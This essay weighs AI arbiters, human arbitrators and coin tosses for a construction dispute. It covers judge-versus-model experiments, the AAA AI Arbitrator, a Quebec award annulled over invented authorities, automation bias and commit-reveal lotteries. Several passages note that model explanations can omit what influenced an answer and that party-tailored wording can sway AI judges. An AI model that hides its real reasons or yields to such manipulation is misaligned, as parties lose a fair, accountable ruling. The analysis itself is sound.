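Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge saw one of four versions of the case. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and a precedent (an earlier decision on the same legal question) either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. A judge who followed the law should have given some weight to the precedent and none to the defendant's character, which was legally irrelevant.

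The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rate at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

The study had only 32 judges by Spamann and Klöhn's count, or 31 according to later papers. With about 16 judges for each defendant, the margin of error on the 45-point difference is about 30 points either way, so sympathy probably did matter, but how much is unclear. The precedent was also weak, and a sample this small might have missed a modest effect from it.

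The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's character, which seems to have mattered most. A losing party who read them would have seen no sign of its influence. Turpin and colleagues found that language models' explanations can also omit factors that influenced their answers.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same appeal to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. It resembled the 91 students at leading US law schools who took part in an earlier experiment. Spamann and Klöhn ran that experiment to test whether students could stand in for judges, and concluded that they could not (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2023).

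Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it outright to consider sympathy. According to their summary in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, it acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. They call it a formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rules alone.

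### Kansas law or Nebraska law?

In the second experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. Each judge was to imagine sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the claimant or the defendant was more sympathetic.

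Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard instead, so its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which is often the home state of both people if they share one. The choice of law affected how much money the injured person could get, because one state's law capped damages.

Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did. In a 2021 draft, they had called the evidence on rules stronger and reported that many judges chose full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog Conflict of Laws, the researchers report some bias towards claimants and say that judges who were supposed to apply the modern standard tended to follow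 the older rule instead.

The car-accident experiment showed no effect of sympathy. It included nearly twice as many judges as the war-crimes experiment, which is a reason to be careful with the war-crimes result. But a car accident may arouse less feeling than a war crime. Together, the two experiments suggest more strongly that judges depart from the law than that sympathy is the reason.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 and kept the original definition of an error as any departure from the law. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no errors under either the rule or the standard, though some other models did. The judges made errors under both, somewhat more under the standard, but that difference was not statistically significant.

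Errors are easier to identify under Wyoming's rule than under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a standard gives judges discretion, so a judge who reached an unexpected answer may have been exercising that discretion rather than making a mistake. GPT-5 scored perfectly under the standard, which means it always chose the answer that a surface reading supports.

The comparison may favor the models in other ways. Judges normally have clerks to research technical questions like this one. Klerman and Spamann's study was public before GPT-5 came out, so the case may have been in the model's training data. The question also had an expected answer, which many disputes that reach an arbiter lack. Suttle and Lillis found that advocacy swayed models in harder appeals, and Liu's models did respond to sympathy when rating a person's character.

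*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models with judges on criminal sentencing. It uses the judges' average sentence as a rough benchmark, since nobody knows the correct one, and finds that every model came closer to it than the judges themselves did. This is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because a model that reproduced a bias shared by all the judges would score very well.

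### Is departing from the rule a strength?

Posner and Saran leave open whether the models are better judges, and write in their introduction that the answer may depend on centuries-old problems in legal philosophy. The paper's summary, which Claude drafted and they lightly edited, goes further and suggests that departures from formalism are "essential features" of judging. The summary also covers cases where strict application might be desirable, though Posner and Saran add in brackets that they doubt there are many.

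Their argument relies on the law students, who followed the precedent when the judges did not. Experienced judges are presumably better at judging than students, so perhaps part of what judges learn is when a precedent would lead to an unjust result. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" and pointed out that students and AI are both rigid.

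This makes sense of the war-crimes appeal, but judges may be better than students because they are good at running trials and assessing witnesses, and still have grown careless about precedent. The car accident case looks more like carelessness. The researchers varied which state's law each test pointed to, so judges who applied the old rule when the law called for the modern standard were not softening a harsh result. Posner himself said that some of the judges made factual or legal mistakes.

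Others think people should want formalism from a judge. Kieffaber (2026) argues that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a law as written, ought to welcome an AI judge because it would be predictable. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the related claim that language models can make judging more objective by taking subjective choices away from judges.

The builder and the owner have a reason to want a formalist that the public may not have, because their arbitrator's authority comes from the contract. A judge's authority comes from the state and arguably includes some power to prevent injustice. If the two sides agreed that whoever causes a delay pays for it, neither agreed that a likeable builder should pay less. To them, an arbitrator who is moved by sympathy is exercising a power they did not give her rather than showing wisdom.

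But the parties may also share exceptions they never wrote down. Suppose the builder's crew was missing because they spent the day putting out a fire in the owner's house next door. Read literally, the clause makes the builder pay for that day. If asked when they signed, both sides would almost certainly have said the builder shouldn't pay, so a formalist who charges the builder follows the clause's wording but departs from what the parties agreed.

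A swap test can help show whether an arbiter's departure from a rule comes from something both sides accepted or from her feelings about one of them. If the agreement excuses a builder who misses a deadline because he was putting out a fire at the owner's house, it should also excuse the owner when his draughtsmen miss a deadline because they were putting out a fire at the builder's house. If the arbiter would excuse only the builder, her feelings about him probably influenced her. The test does not detect an exception that the arbiter invents and applies equally to both sides, even though it adds to what they agreed.

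A model that follows written rules closely may be a good arbiter for parties who can write down their exceptions, or at least instruct it to recognise any exception that both sides would plainly have accepted before the dispute. Such exceptions would be part of the agreed principle, whereas sympathy was not part of the law GPT-4o was applying, so GPT-4o's disregard of sympathy does not show that this approach would fail. Posner and Saran did not test such an instruction, so the parties would have to try it on invented cases before signing.

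An experienced builder or engineer might recognise an unwritten exception more reliably than a model, because she knows what people in the trade take for granted. She might also find an exception only because she felt sorry for someone, and the war-crimes experiment suggests that her written reasons would not reveal that motive.

### What the builder could find out about either one

A randomised experiment on human arbitrators can show how they behave on average. The 20-point affiliation effect is reason to worry about anyone the owner appoints, but the builder cannot infer from it whether this particular arbitrator is biased. If the arbiter is an AI model, he can run the experiment on the same model that will decide his case.

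An individual arbitrator's past awards are usually too few to show whether he leans toward one side. In the FINRA data, awards had a standard deviation of 60% of the amount claimed, and the arbitrator in an average case had decided about four consumer disputes. The average of four awards has a standard error of 30 points, which is too large to reveal a lean of 14 points. An 80% chance of detecting that lean would require roughly 140 cases. Brokerages can still profit from such noisy records because a small advantage adds up over many cases, but the builder has only one case. He could test a model on 140 old disputes, and the owner's expert could check the results on the same disputes.

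At the hearing, the builder can ask a human arbitrator why the missing crew matters if there were no drawings to work from, and she may realise that it doesn't. He can ask a model the same question, but an answer written after the ruling may only be a new argument for the old result, and arguing with a model can change its answer for bad reasons. Human arbitrators also rationalise, but they have duties and can get into trouble for lying about them. If an arbitrator hid that the owner had paid her, a court might annul the award, the institution might drop her from its list, and she might never work as an arbitrator again.

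The parties cannot hold a model responsible as they could a human arbitrator, but they can hold its provider responsible. For example, a contract could require the provider to pay damages if it ran a model other than the one agreed on or concealed a link to one side. That would deter deliberate cheating but would not prevent a bias the provider did not know about.

The threat of punishment also depends on somebody discovering the misconduct. Human arbitration is weakest here, because an arbitrator who leans towards the party that appointed him leaves no evidence, whereas a secret payment may leave bank records. A human arbitrator is probably the safer choice for the builder if he fears that the owner has corrupted an AI provider and he cannot test the model. The model seems safer if he can test it and mainly worries about ordinary favouritism towards a regular customer.

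Posner said in his lecture that in a close case he still wanted "a human to flip the coin" so that people could argue about the result. This is a strong reason for human judges in public courts, where lawyers, newspapers and higher courts can criticise a judgment and their criticism may change the law. It is a weaker reason in private arbitration, where often only the parties see the award and no higher court will reconsider what "caused" means.

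## Rulings drafted by AI and signed by a human

Parties who want a person to be accountable for the ruling can have a model draft it and a human arbitrator review and sign it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched such a service, the AI Arbitrator, on 3 November 2025. It first handled construction disputes between two parties who argue only in writing, and in 2026 it expanded to commercial disputes of the same type. The builder and the owner could use it for their $60,000 dispute if both agreed.

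The model was trained on the association's own construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, a law firm's briefing from before the launch, puts the number of awards at more than 1,500. The model probably reflects much of how arbitrators treat late drawings. It may also reflect any leaning those arbitrators shared, and the builder can't easily check for one because most awards are private.

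### From filing to award

The current procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, and from the service's own web page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*. If the builder were the claimant, it would go like this:

1. The builder files a short account of the dispute and the arbitration agreement, agrees to use the service and pays $2,500. This covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
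2. The owner has ten business days to agree. If it refuses, the case goes to ordinary AAA arbitration, provided the contract calls for that.
3. The builder submits his arguments and evidence, the owner answers and the builder replies. Each has ten business days.
4. The model summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and the parties check and correct the summaries.
5. The model writes a narrative of the case with a timeline and the key issues. Both sides can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
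6. The model summarises the key issues again for the arbitrator, who can edit them. It then analyses each issue, and she can give feedback on the analysis.
7. The model drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part before she signs it.

The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments, so the arbitrator has about a week for the last two steps.

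The model also picks the arbitrator from the association's roster. This stops the owner from using inside knowledge to strike names, as brokerages do, but the rules do not specify how the model chooses. If it favoured arbitrators who approve drafts quickly, the review would be weaker. A party can object to the arbitrator for bias, and the association will then replace her, but the rules contain no similar right to object to the model.

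By choosing the service, both sides consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision". The web page describes the AI more mildly, as mainly an analytical and summarising tool. In the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the association's chief information and innovation officer, Diana Didia, distinguishes the service from tools that only summarise documents, because it performs substantive legal analysis and proposes outcomes. The builder should go by her description and the rules, since a draft that names a winner could influence the arbitrator far more than a summary would.

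The February rules are a little clearer than the original version, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025). They place the drafting after the parties' comments instead of after the submissions, and they add "revising as needed" to the arbitrator's tasks.

### Figures on speed and cost

The American Arbitration Association advertises that the service resolves cases 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% less. It had published nearly the same figures before the launch, when its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed them to "early testing". Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not produced an award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, so the figures could not have come from finished cases.

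The association gave Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) a more optimistic estimate of 30 to 45 days per case instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%. But if the parties use all the time the rules allow, the three submissions and the award take 35 business days, or 49 calendar days, after the owner agrees, not counting the stage for comments. The estimate therefore seems to depend on parties filing early.

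The price is easier to verify. The builder would pay about 4% of the amount in dispute, and the owner would pay another $2,500 if it counterclaimed.

None of this shows whether the drafts are right. Didia says the American Arbitration Association continuously scores the system's performance, and its *AI Arbitrator* video on guardrails and oversight describes evaluations meant to identify potential bias. But the rules, the web page and the launch announcement give no error rate, no swap-test results and no count of how often arbitrators change the winner. The association presumably has some of these numbers if it monitors the system as closely as Didia describes, and they would be much more useful to the builder than the figures on time savings.

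### One award with several possible histories

By checking the summaries, the builder can point out before anyone rules that the model has overlooked his site diary. Ordinary arbitration usually doesn't offer this chance. Quinn Emanuel suggests that the process may be even more transparent than a typical AAA arbitration, which seems fair for this stage.

However, the parties do not see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. The builder can check from the summaries that the model has the right date for the arrival of the drawings, but he first sees how "caused" was interpreted in the final award, and by then he can't tell whether the interpretation is the AI's or the human arbitrator's.

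Suppose the signed award makes the builder bear the whole $60,000. The model may have proposed that, and the arbitrator may have signed it with or without a careful review. Or the model may have proposed an equal split or a win for the builder, and she overruled it. She may also have influenced the draft earlier by editing the list of issues. Before the launch, Travers Smith suggested that parties would want to know whether the human had confirmed or overturned the AI's decision, and why. The association had given no sign that it would tell them.

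The builder cannot easily find out afterwards either. By accepting the rules, he agrees not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify in any related court case. He can request copies of case documents, but the association decides which ones are privileged or confidential. The rules also specify which version of the rules governs his case, but not which version of the model is used. The web page links to notes for release 1.6, so the system has evidently changed.

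The builder can, however, test something similar with the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched in March 2026. It gives one party a simulated decision in a documents-only construction dispute and uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. The builder could enter a dispute twice with the names exchanged, or try several old disputes before he agrees to the service. The owner could also use the simulator to rehearse. The American Arbitration Association stresses that the simulator is a separate tool for planning and settlement, so its results are only indirect evidence about the arbiter.

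### Five authorities that did not exist

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award. The side that lost the arbitration found evidence that the arbitrator had relied on AI, because the AI had made obvious mistakes.

A care provider called Osman claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for 23 months in which it was not paid. Their agreement required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days and called the deadline strict. The authority refused to pay in autumn 2021, and the notice came in August 2024. Osman and its association argued that the deadline was unlawful because Quebec's civil code forbids parties from changing limitation periods by agreement. The parties had chosen their arbitrator from a list of ten. After a half-day hearing, he upheld the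 deadline and dismissed the claim.

He supported his reasoning with an article by a legal scholar, three court decisions and an arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the three decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal publisher confirmed that the award did not exist. He used no other authorities for his own reasoning and cited others only when summarising the parties' arguments.

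The court had no direct proof that the arbitrator had used AI. The health authority argued that the court should not infer this without expert evidence, but Justice Martin Sheehan found that the invented references were enough to establish it on the balance of probabilities. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and given up his role of checking the result.

Using AI is not itself a ground for annulling an award in Quebec. A court can annul one if the arbitrator significantly violated the agreed procedure. It considers the kind of breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the proceedings and how much it affected the award. Here the invented decisions were central to the reasoning, so a party could reasonably believe that proper checking would have led the arbitrator to reconsider. Sheehan set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

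The arbitrator may still have reached a lawful result. Sheehan rejected the argument about limitation periods and noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction case. Osman won the annulment because the person it had agreed to be bound by had apparently not decided the case, and it could lose again before the new arbitrator.

Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award. It says the judgment is likely to interest courts elsewhere because the Quebec provision closely mirrors the UNCITRAL Model Law and the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards. US courts may be less receptive. The law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts an invented citation alone would be enough to set aside an award there. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a claimant accused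 an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a case, but a federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025 without ruling on the accusation.

### Agreed use and undisclosed use

Unlike Osman, the builder and the owner would have agreed to an AI draft. A court that compares the agreed procedure with the one the arbitrator followed should therefore not object to the draft itself. An arbitrator who signed the draft without reviewing it would breach the rules, which promise a review. The Quebec judgment also relies on public confidence and the secrecy of deliberations, which might count against even agreed delegation, but Sheehan did not have to decide that.

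That breach would be very hard to prove. Sheehan could infer delegation only because the references were false. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the problem of how anyone could detect delegation without such glaring mistakes. A system that draws on a fixed body of documents, as Didia says the association's does, should invent fewer cases, which makes its awards more accurate but also removes the kind of evidence that exposed the Quebec arbitrator.

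### Would the reviewer change a wrong draft?

Travers Smith lists automation bias, people's tendency to favour what a machine has produced, among the concerns parties may have about the service. How much it matters depends on how many wrong drafts the reviewer corrects and how many right ones she spoils. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts name the wrong winner:

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong awards per 100 | Drafts changed per 100 |
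|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Usually defers | 10% | 1% | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| Checks carefully | 60% | 2% | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Overrules too readily | 60% | 8% | 11.2 | 13.2 |

The second reviewer changes some drafts, but her awards are hardly better than unreviewed ones. The association could therefore publish how often arbitrators change the winner without showing whether they review the drafts carefully. A rate of 2% might mean that the drafts are nearly always right or that the reviewers seldom check them carefully.

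Human review is probably good at catching some mistakes. Anyone who looked up the five Quebec authorities would have noticed the problem, and an arbitrator can check a date or a sum against the file. Close questions are harder to review, because a model can argue either side without an obvious mistake, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's models did. An arbitrator who looks only for bad reasoning would presumably sign a draft for whichever side the model favored, so the model's randomness would decide the case.

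Writing out the reasons for a decision also helps catch mistakes in it. The Quebec judgment quotes the Court of Appeal's remark that judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. An arbitrator who starts from reasons an AI has already written may never notice such a mistake.

Didia argues, to the contrary, that an arbitrator may do better with an AI draft than without one. Human arbitrators get tired and work under time pressure, while AI can read every line and check that the pieces fit together. This could well be true on average, and an arbitrator may even improve her results by deferring to a model that is more accurate than she is. But a builder who fears that the model is captured needs a reviewer who would notice, and one who defers because the model is usually right gives him little protection.

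Experience with AI might make arbitrators better at reviewing its drafts, or more inclined to trust them. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who don't. This doesn't show that regular users check AI's work less, or that using AI increased their trust, since people who already trusted it may have been more likely to start using it.

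The association could run an experiment to measure how much arbitrators defer to AI drafts. It could send the same close case to 200 arbitrators. A random half would get a draft ruling in the builder's favor, and the rest would get one in the owner's favor. If 75% of the first group and 35% of the second ruled for the builder, the choice of draft would have changed the share of rulings for the builder by 40 percentage points. A third group with no draft would show how arbitrators rule on their own.

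A simpler safeguard is for the arbitrator to record a provisional ruling before she sees the AI's analysis. If she and the model both rule against the builder, they will have done so without influencing each other's result, although both may have relied on the same AI summaries. If they disagree, she can explain whose result she adopted and why. This would take more of her time and reduce the savings from AI drafting.

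The association could also publish the AI's draft alongside the award, so that the builder could see what the human changed. But this might make arbitrators defer more to the draft, since an arbitrator who departs from it would know that the loser will quote the draft against her. Publishing only the total number of changes across all cases avoids this problem. The total would help future parties decide whether to use the service, though it would not tell the builder what happened in his case.

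### Arbitration without a human

Arbitrus.ai has no human reviewer. Its makers say in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* that it already performs as well as human arbitrators. They tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and graded its opinions themselves. They found no invented sources, no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support the text.

Finding no invented sources in 100 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, even if the count is accurate. These counts also measure only the form of an opinion, and a system could cite only real cases while still reading every unclear clause in the owner's favour. An independent test that swapped the parties' names and used inconclusive evidence would be more persuasive than the makers' own grades.

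Leaving out the human doesn't obviously save the builder money. Arbitrus's makers advertise a flat $10,000 in place of $100,000. For cases under $75,000, they estimate that an efficient human arbitrator costs $10,500 and that Arbitrus can do the job for half that, or about $5,250. The AAA charges $2,500 with a human included. Arbitrus's prices date from early 2025 and may have fallen since.

Nobody can rerun a human arbitrator's edits to an AI draft, but both sides could rerun a fully automated ruling if the AI's makers let them. Courts might not enforce such a ruling, though. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that enforceability under the US Federal Arbitration Act is questionable when no human signs off. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI.

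### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when a court uses it to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. The category also includes similar uses in alternative dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, which a binding award has but a mediator's proposal normally does not. Software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from documents, is excluded.

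The duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027, after the EU postponed the original date of 2 August 2026. The Act can also apply to an American provider if people use the system's output in the EU, so a builder in Lyon might benefit even if the arbitration service were based in New York.

Providers will have to keep logs, state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The Act also requires them to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, adds that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity", and Arbitrus would not fit that description.

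Whoever operates the system, such as an arbitration institution, will receive the accuracy figures, but the Act does not give the losing side a general right to see the AI's draft. An institution could therefore warn its arbitrators about automation bias and keep full logs, and the builder still couldn't tell whether his arbitrator had changed the draft at all.

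## Deciding by lot

If the builder and the owner tossed a coin for the $60,000, the builder would not have to wonder who had influenced the arbiter. They could also draw the arbiter at random and let it rule on the evidence, so that chance would decide only who applies the principle.

American courts commonly assign judges to cases at random, but they punish judges who decide cases at random, as Samaha (2009) describes in *Randomization in Adjudication*. Helen Brown, a family judge in Michigan, had to decide whether two children would spend Christmas Eve with their father or their grandparents. She urged the two sides to agree, found their arguments equally compelling and ordered a coin toss. The state's highest court censured her, though she also faced another charge. Samaha thinks the toss was a rational way to settle a small and evenly balanced question. He adds that random assignment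 also leaves some outcomes to chance, because judges differ and the choice of judge can decide a close case.

### Keeping out every reason

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Peter Stone (2010) argues that every case for deciding by lot rests on a single property, which he calls the sanitizing effect. A lottery makes no use of reasons, good or bad. The owner might bribe, charm or out-argue an arbitrator, but none of these would affect a fair coin toss. The toss would also exclude good reasons, such as evidence from the site diary. According to a review of Stone's later book, *The Luck of the Draw*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his test for using a lottery is whether the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

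A coin toss passes a swap test perfectly. Exchanging the parties' names would change the result in half of all pairs, but so would tossing again with the same names, so the exchange itself has no effect. The coin fails the companion test, which makes a change that should alter the ruling. If the parties replaced their principle with "the owner pays for every delay", the coin would still make the builder pay half the time. A builder who loses the toss has excellent evidence that nobody favoured the owner, but he also knows that the ruling wasn't based on the principle he signed.

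### When a lottery is fair

Broome (1984) asked in *Selecting people randomly* when fairness requires a random choice. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, sets out Broome's resulting theory, which centers on the idea that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a doctor could treat them equally by giving it to neither, but that would waste the kidney. A lottery gives them equal chances, but Broome considers it only partly fair because one patient still goes without. A lottery is worth holding when the good it distributes matters more than the remaining unfairness.

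The parties have little reason to toss a coin for $60,000, because they can divide money. If both sides caused the delay equally, each can bear $30,000. An equal split costs each side the same on average as a coin toss and is just as hard to influence, but neither side risks paying everything. A coin toss makes more sense for something that can't be divided, such as the use of the only crane in a week when two builders need it.

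If the drawings alone were late, the two sides' claims are unequal, but a coin toss gives them equal chances. Broome suggests settling unequal claims by a weighted lottery, which gives the stronger claim a better chance. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected with a case in which two people need the same medicine, one to save her life and the other to save a little finger. He thought it wrong to give the second person even one chance in a thousand of getting it. Piller replies that when claims differ that much, Broome's theory favours satisfying the stronger one without a lottery, and that a weighted lottery seems right when claims are nearly equal.

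The builder and the owner usually disagree about whose claim is valid, which is a different problem from having two valid claims. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the builder is in the right. An arbiter who follows the evidence will be correct 70% of the time. A lottery that gives the builder a 70% chance will pick the right side only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A person or a model also has to estimate the 70%, so the owner again has someone or something to influence.

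### A coin toss that neither side can fix

People can rig or bungle a draw. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987) describes the American draft lottery of 1940, which used the numbers 1 to 9,000. None of the first 2,400 draws produced a number between 300 and 600, which would almost never happen in a well-mixed lottery. Elster also describes how Darius and his rivals agreed that the empire would go to whoever's horse neighed first at an agreed place. Darius rigged the contest by arranging for his horse to be there earlier with a mare.

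The computer scientist Manuel Blum considered a divorced couple who live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the telephone for their car. Neither would believe the other's report of the toss. The solution in Blum (1981), *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, makes one of them commit to a number before the other guesses whether it is even or odd. The builder and the owner could use a similar method:

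1. They agree in writing what the toss will decide, and set a deadline. The builder wins if the total is even, and the owner wins if it is odd.
2. Each side picks a long number at random, puts it in a file with its own name, and publishes only the file's fingerprint.
3. Once both fingerprints are public, both sides publish their files.
4. Each side recomputes the other's fingerprint to check that the number has not changed.
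5. They add the two numbers.

Only one side has to be honest for the toss to be fair. If the builder picks his number at random, the total is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the owner picked, because the owner had to commit without knowing the builder's number.

The names in the files stop one side from copying the other. Without them, the builder could publish the owner's fingerprint as his own, wait for the owner to reveal the number, then reveal the same one. The sum of two equal numbers is always even, so the builder would win every time.

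The weakness is that one side has to publish last. If the owner publishes first, the builder can work out the result and refuse to publish if he has lost, perhaps blaming a broken computer. If a refusal led to a fresh toss, he would win 75% of the time, or 87.5% if he could refuse twice.

The simplest fix is a rule that whoever misses the deadline loses, so that refusing to publish is never better than publishing. Blum relied on a judge who would make a reluctant party finish the protocol. Blockchains have a harder version of the problem, because many strangers may contribute to one random number and there may be no single opponent to declare the winner. Researchers have proposed methods for this case that the builder and the owner don't need. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) randomises the order in which people reveal, which makes it harder for a cheat to arrange to go last. *RANDGENER*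 (2023) discusses schemes in which the other participants can recover a withheld number by running a deliberately slow calculation.

### How much suspicion justifies a coin?

Suppose the builder thinks there is a 70% chance that he is in the right, and that a fair arbiter decides correctly 90% of the time. He wins before a fair arbiter if he is right and the arbiter sees it, or if he is wrong and the arbiter makes a mistake:

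0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Before an arbiter captured by the owner he expects to win 5% of the time, and with a coin 50%. If *c* is the chance that the arbiter is captured, he does better with the arbiter as long as

0.66(1 − *c*) + 0.05*c* > 0.5

This holds when *c* is below 0.16/0.61, or about 26%. The limit depends on how good he thinks his case is:

| Builder's confidence that he is right | Chance of winning before a fair arbiter | Chance of capture above which he prefers a coin |
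|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 60% | 58% | 15% |
| 70% | 66% | 26% |
| 90% | 82% | 42% |
| 100% | 90% | 47% |

A builder who is 70% confident in his case and thinks there is a 30% chance that the arbiter is captured should therefore choose the coin toss. But if the arbiter first passes an audit that rejects 90% of captured arbiters and few fair ones, that 30% falls to about 4%, and he should choose the arbiter.

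A builder who is 50% confident of winning before a fair arbiter would have the same odds with a coin. If the builder cares only about winning, any suspicion that the arbiter is unfair is reason to prefer the coin. Such even odds may be common. Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) describes a game-theory model by Alvaro Sandroni and Leo Katz in which only the most evenly balanced cases go to trial. Real disputes also reach an arbiter because both sides are overconfident, in which case both may prefer the arbiter to a coin.

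The parties would have to agree on a coin toss before the dispute arises, for much the same reason that they should agree on a model in advance. An owner who privately accepts that the builder is probably right expects to win only 34% of the time before a fair arbiter. He would gladly toss a coin instead, so a builder who receives such an offer should probably refuse it.

The coin looks worse if the builder also cares about getting the right answer. Say a correct result is worth $15,000 to him whoever wins, on top of the $60,000 at stake. At 50% confidence, he expects a fair arbiter to be right 90% of the time. He expects both a coin and a captured arbiter to be right half the time, since the owner deserves to win half the time. The highest chance of capture he should accept then rises from zero to 18%. At 70% confidence, it rises from 26% to 34%.

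### What a coin would encourage

Samaha warns that if courts tossed coins for every case, people would bring "outlandish claims". An owner with no case could demand $60,000 from a punctual builder and collect $30,000 on average. Before a fair arbiter who errs 10% of the time, the same claim would be worth $6,000 on average, minus the cost of arguing it.

The coin also removes the builder's reason to finish on time. With a fair arbiter, he expects to pay $54,000 if he caused the delay and $6,000 if he did not, so not causing a delay is worth $48,000 to him. Even with a 26% chance that the arbiter is captured, it is worth about $35,500. If the owner can force a coin toss whether or not the builder caused the delay, it is worth nothing. Two firms that both want the building finished on time might therefore choose an arbiter that could be captured over a fair coin, even though each expects to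 be in the right only half the time.

The parties could toss a coin only to break ties, such as when an AI arbiter's ruling depends on which side's submission it reads first. That would screen out hopeless claims, but a party with a weak case would gain by confusing the arbiter, as it would under an equal split.

The parties may do better to toss the coin when they sign the contract. If the builder wants losses with overlapping causes split equally and the owner wants them split by fault, they can toss for the wording before either knows whom it will help. The chosen rule then becomes part of the principle they share, and an arbiter can apply it to what they later do.

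### Drawing juries in Athens

The best-known system for selecting decision-makers by lot comes from ancient Athens. *Assessing randomness in case assignment* (Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern, 2019) describes how the city chose 6,000 people from about 30,000 qualified male citizens, then drew 501 of them at random for a court. Especially important cases could have up to 2,501 jurors. Officials made the draw with a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots for citizens' tokens and a tube that released coloured dice. The jurors swore not to discuss the case with one another and voted by secret ballot.

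Marcondes and colleagues call such a draw a "firewall" between the parties and the people who judge them. A litigant who had bribed 300 of the 6,000 in advance could expect about 25 of them in a court of 501, which would help him only if the vote was close.

A firewall of this kind works only if the parties can check it. Marcondes and colleagues criticise Brazil's Supreme Court for keeping its procedure for assigning cases secret from the parties. Secrecy lets insiders with special access tamper unseen, although officials may defend it as a protection against tampering. The builder and the owner can avoid this problem by making the draw themselves with the coin-toss protocol.

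Even a well-run draw could not correct for who was left out of the pool. The Athenians excluded women, slaves and foreigners, so a foreigner in a dispute with a citizen would have faced a court made up entirely of citizens, whether it had 501 jurors or 2,501.

### Drawing one model from a pool

The builder and the owner could agree on five models when they sign the contract and draw one after both have sealed their submissions. They would add their secret numbers as before, divide the total by five, and use the remainder to pick the model. If one side refuses to reveal its number, the other side should choose the model. Using the revealed number alone would be a mistake, because the side that refused would have seen both possible results and could pick the one it preferred.

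If the arbiter is drawn by lot, neither side can tailor its submission to a known model. Suppose the owner finds wording that raises his chance of winning from 50% to 80% with one of five models and leaves it at 50% with the other four. He would win 80% of the time if he knew that model would decide, but 56% of the time if the model were drawn at random. The protection is weaker if the same wording works on several models. That seems likely, because Suttle and Lillis found that AI judges of various sizes agreed on which advocate was the least persuasive.

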